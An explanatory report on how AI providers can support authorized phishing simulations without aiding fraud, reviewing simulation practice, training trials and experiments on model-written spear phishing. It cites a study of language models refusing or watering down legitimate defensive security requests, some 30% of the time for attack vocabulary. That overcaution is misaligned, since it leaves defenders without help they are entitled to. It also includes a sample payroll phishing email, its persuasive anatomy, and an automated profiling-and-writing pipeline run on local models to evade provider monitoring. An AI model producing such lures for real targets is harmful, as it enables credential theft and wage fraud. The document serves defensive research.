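# Supporting Authorized Phishing Simulations Without Equipping Real Fraudsters

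## What a phishing simulation is and why AI providers cannot tell it from fraud

A phishing simulation is a fake phishing message that an organization uses to test or train its own people. It imitates a fraudster's message, which may warn of a problem with an account or announce a parcel, and asks the reader to open a link or an attachment. A reader who does so loses nothing and usually lands on a page of advice. Health services and universities run simulations, and a small industry sells them. Many of the people who write these messages now want an AI model to do it. The companies that train AI models and offer access to them (the providers) therefore get the same requests for convincing phishing messages from people with a good reason to want them and from criminals.

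### Phishing and its variants

Phishing is a form of social engineering. *Phishing Guidance* (2023), by the American security bodies CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, defines social engineering as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, or doing something that helps an attacker get into a system. In phishing, the attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a colleague, a bank or the IT department, usually to get login details or install malicious software.

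Official definitions of phishing differ in scope. The *phishing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, collects several; some mention only email and fake websites, while others cover any deception by computer. CISA's *Phishing* (2021), a short primer from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists spear phishing (written for one particular recipient, using facts about that person), whaling (aimed at a high-profile person), vishing (by voice) and smishing (by text message). *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on phishing written by language models, adds quishing, in which a QR code carries the link. Attackers also write to people on workplace chat services such as Slack and Teams, and internet telephony lets them fake the number a phone displays. Vendors sell simulated versions of several of these, so a request to a model may be for a telephone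 script rather than an email.

### One simulation from start to end

NHS England's *NHS simulated phishing tool user journey* describes how a hospital or other body in the English health service gets a simulation. The organization first fills in a form, which, according to NHS England's *Simulated phishing training tool*, covers the start date, the number of addresses (up to 30,000 in one campaign) and the choice of email, and records that the organization has obtained the right level of authorization. A campaign manager then gets in touch to set the date.

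The next step is to choose a pretext, the invented story that gives the reader a reason to act. NHS organizations pick one from a catalogue of ready-made emails, which the service updates every three months. The choice matters because some stories fool almost anyone and others almost no one. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) gives a method for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot. The rater counts cues of 23 kinds, such as a misspelling, a link that hides its true address, a generic greeting or a false deadline, and then scores how well the story fits the recipients' jobs and current events. An unpaid invoice, for instance, is a better lure for an accounts clerk than for a nurse. An email with few cues and a close fit is hard to detect. Microsoft, which builds a simulation tool into its office software, uses statistics for the same problem. Its *Get started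 using Attack simulation training* describes a "predicted compromise rate", which draws on the results of earlier simulations to estimate the share of recipients a given message will catch.

The link in the email also has to lead somewhere, often to an imitation login page and then to a landing page with advice. The email itself has to get past the target's mail filters, which are designed to block such messages, so the NHS campaign manager tests whether local filtering will stop it. Unlike a fraudster, the manager has the organization's help. Its mail administrators sometimes assist with the tests, and it adds the relevant domains to its settings before launch.

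NHS England's current software sends all the emails at once, which is not ideal. NPSA's *Don't take the bait* (2017), a guide from a British security authority and the University of Bath, warns against sending one message to too many people who work close together, because their responses depend on how many others received it. Over the next two weeks or more, NHS England's software records who opens the email, clicks the link, enters a password, deletes the message or reports it, but it does not keep the passwords.

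The usual measures calculated from these records are the click rate (the share of recipients who open the link), the reporting rate and the share who give up their credentials. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns that a large US research university ran between 2016 and 2020, covering 19,341 employees. The click rate was 12.47% and the reporting rate was 5.62%. Some employees clicked first and reported afterwards.

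The last stage is the debriefing. At the university, a click led straight to a teaching page. In the NHS, people who enter a password see a page with a link to a training video, and by default the system assigns them a course to finish within seven days. NHS England emails them to say that the message was part of an internal campaign and shows them the message they fell for. People who reported it can get a congratulatory note instead. The organization receives a final report and a recommendation to run another simulation soon and compare the results. However, *Phishing attacks*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautions that no training package can teach people to spot every attempt.

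### Where AI models come in

AI tools now exist for nearly all of these steps. *Introducing Our KnowBe4 AI Agents* (Grimes, 2026) describes those that KnowBe4, a seller of simulations, offers its customers. One writes email templates at a difficulty that the customer can set with the NIST scale. Another uses each employee's role and past results to select an existing template and schedule when it is sent. Other tools handle "callback" lures (such as a fake bill with a phone number to call), choose landing pages and assign training to people who fail. A customer can also upload a video of its chief executive and get back a deepfake in which the executive tries to trick the staff. An "orchestration" tool plans, launches and manages the whole process for each employee.

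Grimes writes that templates chosen by AI trick people more often than templates chosen by human administrators, but gives no figures, and the post is an advertisement. It is more useful as a list of AI tools, which covers every step of a simulation except approval. Grimes mentions permission only once, in a parenthesis about the deepfake video.

This work poses a problem for a model provider only when it involves writing the message, the phone script or the fake executive's lines. Other tasks, such as choosing a send time or assigning a course, look like ordinary office work.

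### Who asks for this material

In-house security teams want messages that suit their own workplace. They may also want several nearly identical versions. For example, NPSA advises teams testing whether a logo makes people more trusting to change only the logo between messages. The person who writes a message may not be the person who sends it. Microsoft's tool has a separate role for staff who create messages that an administrator can launch later.

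Testing firms run simulations for clients. Visionist's *Ethical Phishing Campaign*, a listing on the British government's online marketplace, offers custom emails, vishing, spear phishing, whaling and red teaming (imitating a real attacker to test an organization's defences). Such a firm needs the same kind of facts about real people at the client that a criminal spear phisher needs, and the client authorizes the work in a contract that the model provider has never seen. CISA's assessors do similar work for free-standing organizations, and CISA reports that in eight out of ten of them at least one person fell for the phishing attempt.

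Simulation vendors such as KnowBe4 need many templates and must update them as real attacks change. Vendors often write a template before there is a target, so there is no one who could consent.

Researchers may not have a target. Chen and colleagues found 56 studies that used language models to generate phishing content, some to measure how people respond and others to test the filters meant to catch it. A researcher testing a filter may well ask for messages that evade it, a request that looks highly suspicious out of context.

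### The same words with and without permission

Here is an invented message of the kind all of these people might want:

> Hi Sam, we are moving payroll to a new system on Friday. Please sign in through the link below before then so that this month's pay reaches you on time. Thanks, Human Resources

It has the four parts that Chen and colleagues find in phishing messages generally: a pretext (the new payroll system), an action for the reader to take (sign in), a cue that presses the reader to comply (Friday, and the pay) and something that makes the action possible (the link). Suppose Sam's employer has approved a test and its security team sends this message. Sam clicks, types a password that nobody stores, and gets a short lesson. If a thief sends the same message and Sam responds the same way, the thief uses the password to log in to the payroll system and redirect Sam's wages. The two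 cases differ only in who asked for the message, whom it reached and what happened after the click, and a model that writes the text has no direct information about any of these.

The security team also cannot solve the problem by asking for something tamer, because a simulation is worth running only if it resembles real phishing. Microsoft even lets customers take real phishing messages that its filters have caught, remove the dangerous parts and send the criminals' own text to staff as a simulation. The four American agencies note that attackers, in turn, use GoPhish, a free program that security teams use to run simulations.

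The same difficulty arises in other security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending live computer systems in a US competition. Every request was legitimate. The three models, all from 2024 and long since superseded, refused or gave watered-down help 12.2% of the time. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict the refusals, flags for attack-related vocabulary and claims of authorization did little better than chance, but a numerical representation of each request's whole meaning did well. They suggest that the models were reacting to how close a request's meaning was to harmful material, and that a defender's question about an attack is close in meaning to an attacker's.

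A newer model may read requests much better than those three did. That should help when a student asks how a piece of malicious software works, because explaining malware is different from supplying it. It helps less with Sam's payroll email, where the two requests match in both wording and meaning. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests current models, splits each of 430 tasks about software flaws into three phases: explaining the flaw, producing a minimal demonstration that it exists, and writing an exploit that an attacker could use. A provider can permit the first phase and hesitate at the third. Phishing is harder to divide this way. A model can explain how payroll scams work without writing a scam email, but the security team needs the finished email, and leaving out the link would barely hinder a thief who already has one.

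Context can still change how likely a request is to be legitimate. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude to be more forthcoming when the business deploying it makes a user's story more plausible, for example by stating that its users are often skilled professionals. It also warns against judging a request harmful by its superficial features. But it tells Claude to refuse real help towards weapons of mass killing even to someone who is probably a vaccine researcher, because one mistake would do too much harm. A fake payroll email is far less dangerous but can still be used to empty someone's bank account, and the constitution leaves ambiguous cybersecurity requests to more specific guidance.

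### Where a provider can act

Providers' defences against misuse, which they call safeguards, are the refusals they train into a model, classifiers, monitoring and account bans. A classifier is a separate automatic filter that reads requests or answers and blocks some kinds. If it reads only the text, it has the same trouble as the model in telling whether Sam's email is for a simulation or for fraud.

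How much a mistake matters depends on uplift, the part of a criminal's success that would not have happened without the model. A thief gains little from having a model write a payroll message he could have typed in two minutes, but may gain a lot if it lets him write to ten thousand employees, each with the right name and the right manager. Uplift also depends on what other tools are available. Fraudsters can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no provider's safeguards apply. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals therefore fall mainly on defenders. That is plausible, but they measured only defenders' requests and have no figures on what attackers do after a refusal.

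A provider has several places to step in, and most of them lie outside the text:

- The model's answer. The model can write the message, decline, ask a question or offer something less ready to use. It can do this for anyone, at once, but it has only the conversation and the deployer's instructions to go on.
- The user's account. A provider can check who someone is and what work they do, then loosen the safeguards for them, an arrangement known as verified access. This deals with who is asking. It does not stop an approved user from passing the results to somebody else, which is called diversion.
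- The campaign. A provider, or the platform that sends the emails, can ask for campaign authorization: proof that the organization being tested has agreed to this particular test. Sam's employer can give that proof and a thief cannot.
- The material. A provider can add a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a detector recognize generated text, or a simulation platform can supply links that lead only to its own harmless pages.
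- Monitoring afterwards. An account that claims to test one hospital's staff but has produced a hundred messages to the customers of a bank stands out, even if each message on its own would pass.

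## What simulated phishing achieves for the organizations that run it

Organizations run phishing simulations to train staff, measure how likely they are to fall for an attack, and test email filters and reporting channels. A provider deciding whether to help with Sam's payroll email needs to know how much good such emails do, which depends on their purpose. Most of the research is about training, where the benefits look small.

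A simulated phishing campaign that trains people or counts their clicks cannot also test the mail filters, because the security team has to tell the filters to let its messages through. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. In each of two months, the security team set up these exceptions wrongly for one group of staff, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of that group's messages. A team that wants to test its filters needs a separate exercise, which no employee has to see. Researchers can also use synthetic company phishing emails, such as those in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), a collection made for behavioral and machine-learning research.

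### Training trials with an untrained group

The San Diego trial tested the usual arrangement, in which a click leads straight to a lesson. In 2023, the hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one simulated email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. In four groups, people who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either generic or based on the email they had just fallen for. In the fifth group, people who clicked saw an error page that did not mention phishing.

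The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for differences between the emails, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the click rates. For three of the ten emails, more than 15% of every group clicked. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the seven earlier emails. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference. People who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year before.

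One reason is that few people take the lessons. Only staff who click on a simulated phishing email see one, typically about a tenth of them in a given month. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24% of the lessons. The completion rate was about the same the first time staff saw a lesson, so fatigue alone does not explain it.

People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who left theirs unfinished. The lesson may have helped, or people who were already careful may have been more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because careful people would also have finished the static pages, yet finishing those was not linked to lower odds of clicking. But staff finished the interactive lessons less often than the static pages, so those who did may have been unusually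 careful.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested courses that staff take before receiving a simulated phishing email. At an American financial technology company, 6,023 employees watched video lectures, 6,026 watched the lectures and then did exercises with sample phishing emails, and 462 had no training until the experiment was over. Each person then received one simulated email. Among trained employees, 10.5% clicked and 9.7% reported the email, compared with 9.8% and 8.9% of untrained employees. Neither difference was statistically significant.

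This result is weaker evidence than one would expect from an experiment with 12,511 people. The company needed most of its staff trained for compliance reasons, so the untrained group had only 462 people. That group's click rate is therefore uncertain by nearly three percentage points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of the size found in San Diego. It also could not show whether people learn from the simulations themselves, because nobody received a second one.

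### Why other studies report larger effects

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. Through 2024, they sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies under one owner. Anyone who clicked a link, opened an attachment or gave away information had to finish a short course before returning to normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

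The researchers describe no untrained group, so there is no way to tell how much the rate would have fallen without training. No employee received the same template twice, and the 31 templates had success rates ranging from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have halved the rate by itself. Holidays also affected the rate, which was lowest, at 2.8%, in August, when much of the staff was away. In hiring periods, new recruits made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the failures, which is some evidence that training works, although newcomers also know less about what their company's genuine emails look like.

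Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, and they credit the immediate feedback. Chance could produce a similar number. Over the whole year, 5.1% of the emails succeeded. If someone fails on the third of ten emails and has a 5.1% chance of failing on each later one, they have about a 69% chance of getting through the remaining seven without another failure, even with no training. People who fail are probably more gullible than average and so more likely to fail again, which means the courses may still have helped, but the 70% figure is not enough to show that they did.

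In the logs of the American university described in the previous section, employees who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, against 9.3% for those who had not clicked. This difference doesn't show that clicking is habit-forming or that the lesson backfires, because some people may click more than others, before and after any lesson.

Hydari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with two corrections. The first reweights the records so that people who clicked and people who did not have similar histories of clicks and reports, since those histories affect both who gets a lesson and who clicks next. The second estimates how prone each person is to clicking, using details such as their first recorded response, job status and department. Without either correction, a click appears to raise the chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage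 points. The figure is 7.1 points with both corrections and 1.4 with only the second. The researchers treat 7.1 and 1.4 as the upper and lower limits of the real effect. At the lower limit, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent effect comes from lasting differences between people.

Another common method, which compares each employee with their own average, gives minus 8.8 points on the same data, but this figure is an artifact of short records. With only about ten emails per person, one click noticeably raises that person's average, so their results on the remaining emails look good by comparison. A security team could easily mistake the figure for proof that its training works.

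Even the corrected figures do not isolate the effect of the lesson, because everyone who clicked was also shown one. The San Diego trial does isolate it, through its error-page group, so it deserves the most weight here. Its main weakness as a reply to Tóth and colleagues is that its staff could close the training page, while theirs had to finish a course, and compulsory lessons might work better. However, Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Lain and colleagues in which compulsory training did no better than voluntary training, and a lesson did no better than an email warning people of the consequences of failing again. They also note that the early laboratory studies, which found large benefits, used volunteers who sometimes spent 15 minutes on the material. For the kind of training most employers now run, the most plausible estimate is a reduction of one or two percentage points.

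### Rating how hard a message is to spot

In the San Diego study, click rates differed far more between emails than between the trained and untrained groups. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a notice about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June could report that its click rate had fallen from 31% to 2%, even if nobody had learned anything. Rates differed even when the topics were similar to each other, as only 7.6% clicked on an email about enrolling for benefits.

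The NIST Phish Scale is meant to make such numbers comparable. Under Dawkins and Jacobs's rules, a cue that appears twice generally counts twice. Up to eight cues is "few", nine to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many". To judge how well the story fits the audience, the rater scores it 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 on each of five elements, adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, which covers earlier training and warnings. A total of 18 or more is a strong fit, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is weak.

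Take the email to Sam about the new payroll system. Suppose that it comes from an address that closely resembles the employer's, and that the words "Sign in to payroll" hide a link to the same false domain. It then has eight fairly clear cues:

- the imitation domain in the sender's address
- the same domain in the link
- link text that hides the real address
- no name or contact details for the sender
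- a request for a password
- a deadline
- the imitation of a business process
- the pose as a colleague

The hint that Sam's pay might otherwise be late could count as an implied threat, which would make nine. The story might score as follows if the whole staff receives it:

| Element | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a workplace process | 6 | This employer usually announces payroll changes by email |
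| Is relevant to the recipients' work | 4 | Everyone gets paid, but few people work on payroll |
| Fits current events | 4 | Payday is near, but no real change of system is under way |
| Makes people worry about not clicking | 6 | Their pay might arrive late |
| Earlier training or warnings | 2 | Staff took a general course that did not mention payroll scams |

The total is 20 minus 2, or 18, which is a strong fit. With eight or nine cues, the scale rates the email "very difficult" to detect. Suppose the email is unchanged but the employer warned everyone about payroll scams last week. The last score rises to 8, so the total drops to 12 and the fit becomes medium. The email is still "very difficult" if it has eight cues but only "moderately difficult" if it has nine, so the rating now depends on whether the rater sees a threat in the remark about Sam's pay.

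The scale predicts clicks. Rozema and Davis had the company's security staff use it to rate 19 templates before sending them, and the click rates were 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium and 15.0% for hard. They conclude that an organization can improve its results, deliberately or not, by choosing emails that are easier to spot, and they recommend reporting results separately for each level of difficulty. But click rates only about doubled from easy to hard, compared with a 17-fold range in San Diego, so two emails with the same rating may still get very different click rates.

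The cue count is the more doubtful half of the scale. It includes things that make an email persuasive, such as a deadline or a trusted sender, so adding one can make the scale rate the email as easier to detect. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, tested 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, and their preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking. Rozema and Davis worry that the scale will stop working once AI removes the bad grammar and implausible stories it relies on. That may be too pessimistic, since none of the cues in Sam's email is a language mistake. Rozema and Davis also propose measuring difficulty without judging cues, by sending each email to a large enough untrained group and using that group's click rate.

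### Whether realistic simulations work better

A more convincing email helps training in one way, because more people click and so more people see the lesson. At San Diego's average completion rate, the vacation email would lead about 7% of the staff to finish a lesson, and the Outlook email less than half a percent. But the vacation email, which fooled a third of the staff, was a stock template from Proofpoint, a simulation vendor, so security teams do not need an AI model to get that result.

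The case for AI therefore depends on tailoring, and there is little evidence on whether tailoring helps people learn. None of the experiments above compared what people learned from AI-written or personalized emails with what they learned from templates. In San Diego, lessons built around the actual email did not consistently beat generic ones, but that experiment tested tailored lessons, not tailored emails. Tóth and colleagues found that personalized emails deceived people slightly more often, with a correlation of only 0.046, but this result doesn't show whether people learned more from them.

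For *Department-Specific Security Awareness Campaigns*, Pfister, Apruzzese and Pekaric (2025) interviewed 16 employees of a multinational company and surveyed 93 people in human resources and accounting at nine organizations. Many found their training too generic and preferred short videos and realistic scenarios. Human resources staff receive job applications that contain malicious software, while accountants receive false invoices, so a generic simulated email about a parcel prepares neither group very well. However, the survey measured preferences, and people do not always learn most from the format they like.

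A study by Hydari and colleagues offers some indirect support for realistic simulations. They compared the persuasion tactics in successive emails, such as urgency or an appeal to authority. A click on the first email raised the chance of a click on the second by 4.1 percentage points when the two had no tactics in common, and by 11.1 points when their tactics were identical. People seem to be vulnerable to particular tricks more than to phishing in general, which is a reason to have them practice on the tricks attackers currently use.

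Rozema and Davis also found a hint that training helps most with difficult emails, where its benefit was nine or ten percentage points larger than with easy ones. This comparison relies on the untrained people who happened to get a difficult email, probably fewer than 200 of the 462. The same vendor supplied the emails and the lessons, so the lessons may have covered exactly those emails.

Realism matters more for measurement. If real attackers now send fluent, well-researched messages (the next section covers how much AI improves them), an organization that tests its staff with clumsy ones will underestimate its risk. Rozema and Davis mention that one of them recently failed his organization's annual phishing test, which used AI-written lures on a trial basis. But too much tailoring makes results hard to compare. If a tool writes a separate email for every employee, each person takes a different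 test, and a change in the click rate may only mean that the tool wrote better emails. A team that wants to track its risk over time needs a limited set of realistic emails of known difficulty, each sent to many people. That is a much smaller request to a model provider than thousands of individual messages full of personal details.

### The case for simulations when training does little

Many security teams accept that training has limits but still run simulations, partly because of the volume of email. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. If its defences were right about 99.9% of the rest, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious messages would still reach staff. Scott Currie, the hospital's security chief, therefore relies on training as well as technology, even though his institution produced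 the discouraging trial.

If staff responded to those 15,000 messages as they did to the simulated ones, the trial's reduction of 1.7 percentage points would prevent about 250 clicks a month and leave well over 1,500, when an attacker may need only one. Ho and colleagues suggest that a limited budget would do more good spent on technical protection, such as hardware login keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. Rozema and Davis would also put technical controls first, but keep some training and aim it at particular roles.

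The argument for simulations as a way to measure is stronger. Without them, the hospital could not have discovered how little its lessons were achieving or that a vacation notice would fool nearly a third of its staff. To learn such things, an organization has to run its simulations as experiments, with a group that gets no lesson and emails of comparable difficulty. It also has to clean the data. In two early months of the San Diego trial, Microsoft's software followed some of the links to check them, and the analysts had to remove those visits before counting the human clicks.

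Defenders of simulations also cite employees' reports of suspicious emails as a benefit. A security team that receives one early report can block the message and delete it from other inboxes, so a few alert employees can protect everyone else. In the experiment by Rozema and Davis, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes of the email going out. Depending on the training group, the first report came before the first click for 36% to 55% of the templates. At Walmart, Jacobs and colleagues recorded a reporting rate of 16.81%, more than twice the click rate of 7.22%.

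These figures show that reporting can work as a defence, and a simulation is a practical way to find out whether it does in a given organization. They do not show that simulations make people report more or faster. Training had no significant effect on the number or speed of reports in the Rozema and Davis experiment, and Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting. In the university logs that Hydari and colleagues studied, people who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. Much of the protection may therefore come from a small group of habitual reporters. Reporting also helps mainly against mass phishing, because when a criminal emails a single accounts clerk, no colleague receives the same email and can report it first.

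## How much language models improve a phishing message

To fool one accounts clerk, a criminal has to find out who the clerk is and what the clerk works on, then write a message that fits. This takes time, so most phishing is a single email sent to thousands of people. A language model can do the research and the writing in about a minute, for a few cents. Uplift depends on how many more people fall for the model's messages.

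Few researchers have measured how much language models improve a phishing message. Chen and colleagues note that most studies assess whether a model's output looks like plausible phishing, and that fewer count clicks, disclosures of information or payments. In the main experiment that counted clicks on personalized messages, AI nearly doubled the click rate among comparable people. A human writer with seven minutes per message did much better than the AI.

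### An experiment on 7,700 university staff

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security conference, 2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested AI-written spear phishing on the staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. The experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training, and all staff were warned a week before it began that fake phishing emails were coming.

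The researchers began with 7,741 email addresses and found public information on the web about 4,010 of the owners. For most of these people, software collected the text of a few web pages, and language models condensed the parts about the person into a profile. A model then chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones, such as the organizer of an academic conference, and wrote the person an email from that sender. The researchers ran small open-weight models on their own hardware, because a criminal might do the same to keep a provider from seeing the activity. They used a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to help prepare one of these models.

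For comparison, a senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote emails by hand to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier training or an invitation, written by GPT-4o, to a staff survey.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
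|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the click rate for the AI-personalized emails as 10.0%, because for that group they divide by the number of emails sent instead of the number delivered. They compare this with the 3.9% average for the two generic emails and conclude that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate.

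That overstates the effect, because everyone who got a personalized email had some presence on the web, whereas 86% of those who got a generic one had none. An address that appears nowhere online may well belong to someone who rarely checks it, and about a sixth of the emails to such addresses never arrived.

The researchers anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information. Of the 547 that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. The AI's 10.4% click rate is about 1.8 times as high, but with so few clicks in the comparison group, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.25 to 2.5.

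The comparison also relies on only two generic emails, a password notice and a survey. The model's tailored invitations worked better than both, but click rates for stock templates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% in the San Diego trial described in the previous section, so a better generic email might have beaten them.

### When more information did not help

The researchers divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of their profiles. Among people with short profiles, AI-personalized emails had a click rate of 12.7%, compared with about 5.5% for generic emails. The rates were 12.1% and about 6.6% for medium profiles, and 6.3% and about 5.5% for long ones. Personalization therefore made almost no difference for the people with the most information online.

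These people do not seem to have been more careful than the rest, since they clicked on generic emails about as often. Czybik and colleagues think the models handled long profiles badly, paraphrasing and drifting off the subject instead of picking one telling detail. They compared the most frequent words in each profile with those in the resulting email and found almost no overlap for 70% of long profiles, 65% of short ones and 62% of medium ones. The difference is small, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, the weakness may well disappear in better models.

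The results for the hand-written emails are a reason to expect model-written ones to improve. Their 24.2% rate comes from only 99 people, but even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 17%. The writer worked from the same sort of web pages as the models and chose from the same invented senders, so the difference lay in how well each used the material. There is little reason to treat the human's rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, as Czybik and colleagues do, because a person with seven minutes per message is not working at the limit of what is possible. In a small trial with consenting participants, ChatGPT already built better profiles than the local models did, and far stronger models are available now.

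The warning a week earlier and the university's regular training probably kept the click rates down. The university also let the emails past its spam filter, which would normally make a simulation look more dangerous than a real attack. This probably made little difference here, because the university's filters flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers exposed to them.

### Why another experiment found a click rate of 54%

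Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported a much higher figure in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), and published the same results in a journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026). They randomly divided 101 people into four groups of about 25. The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that people checked and corrected where necessary.

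The recruitment explains much of the difference from Braunschweig. Heiding and colleagues found their participants through flyers and university mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails based on the information they gave when signing up. The participants were therefore expecting a message from a stranger about their own field, whereas the Braunschweig staff were expecting a phishing test and had instructions to delete anything suspicious.

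The participants were also easy to write for. Most were students or researchers, and they had told the team where they studied or worked and in what field. This helped the AI find the right person, and the AI collected accurate and sufficient information about 88% of its targets.

The generic email was weak. Heiding and colleagues took a real spam message offering a workshop for a fee and toned it down until ordinary mail programs accepted it. They expected fewer than 5% of people to click, but 12% did, about twice the rate for generic emails to comparable staff in Braunschweig. This suggests that Heiding's participants clicked readily on almost anything.

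The finding that AI matched human experts may also depend on the audience. The experts wrote one email, about a research project that spanned several disciplines, and sent it to all 24 people in their group. The AI wrote a separate email for each person, using details such as recent projects and collaborators. For an audience this uniform, researching each person brought no detectable gain over one well-aimed message. Heiding and colleagues point out that the experts' email would probably fail with a more varied audience, where the AI's method should still work.

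With such small groups, a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 71%, so AI could be considerably better or worse than the experts. A formatting mistake may also have affected the experts' rate. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link covered several lines of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

Heiding and colleagues' study is better evidence that AI's phishing improved quickly. In an earlier experiment with 112 people by some of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails reached click rates of up to 44%, and human experts' emails reached up to 79% (as summarized by Czybik and colleagues). Heiding and colleagues also judged how much editing the AI's emails needed. They would have left 25% unchanged in 2023 and 71% in 2024.

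The 54% and 12% are not rates for real attacks, although Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that gives the same two numbers for AI-enabled phishing operations and traditional campaigns. Braunschweig is a better guide to what happens when emails reach people at work who did not sign up to receive them.

### What a message costs and what it earns

The researchers in Braunschweig spent about $120, mostly on computing, to produce 4,010 personalized emails. Each email cost about $0.03 and took about 45 seconds. Heiding and colleagues used commercial models and paid about $0.04 per email. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took them an average of 34 minutes per person.

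Humans write better phishing emails than AI, but not by enough to make up for their higher cost. At the Braunschweig click rates, the AI needed about 29 cents' worth of computing for each click, while the human writer needed about 29 minutes of skilled work. A criminal targeting one finance director may still prefer to write the email by hand, but AI is far cheaper for a criminal who needs any ten employees out of thousands to click.

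Heiding and colleagues estimated what this is worth with a simple formula:

> profit per email = (chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money × average takings) − cost

They put the average takings at $136. Nobody has good data on how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to commercial websites become customers, with 2.35% as the middle value. An AI-written email cost them about nine cents, including a minute of labor at the global average wage. At a click rate of 54%, each email then earns $1.72, for a profit of $1.63. They estimated that building the software would cost $16,120, which a criminal would recover after about 9,900 emails.

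The result depends heavily on the click rate. At the 10.4% from Braunschweig, each email earns only 33 cents, and the criminal must send about 66,000 to break even. If only 0.6% of clicks lead to money, the study's most pessimistic assumption, the emails earn slightly less than they cost. However, a thief who diverts wages or company payments may take far more than $136.

Heiding and colleagues also conclude that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their calculation assumes that human experts spend 30 minutes on every recipient, although in the experiment they wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 24 people, half an hour is little more than a minute each, which brings the cost close to the AI's. The large gain in profit therefore applies to audiences that need individual messages, and a criminal gains much less from AI when one good email suits everybody.

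### Which personal details make a difference

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make a message more persuasive. They asked 180 working adults in the United States about their jobs, then had GPT-4o write each of them phishing emails at four levels of detail. Each person rated how convincing up to eight emails were and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

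| What the model knew | Average rating out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the highest level of detail clearly increased the share of people who said they would open the link. Names, job titles and duties are often on a staff page, where a model can find them. A coworker's name and the project the two people share are harder to discover from outside. A security team can look them up, so it could easily produce a more convincing simulation than any outsider could send.

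Personal details also raised suspicion when they were wrong or out of place. One participant was asked for lesson plans but does not write any. In a third of the comments about personal details, participants cited them as a reason for suspicion. Participants were even more critical of the use of email, and 58 of 62 comments on the channel were negative. Some said such a request would normally come by phone or Microsoft Teams, which a model may not be able to infer from a person's job title.

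Among participants who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, a security team will hear less often about the most carefully tailored attacks.

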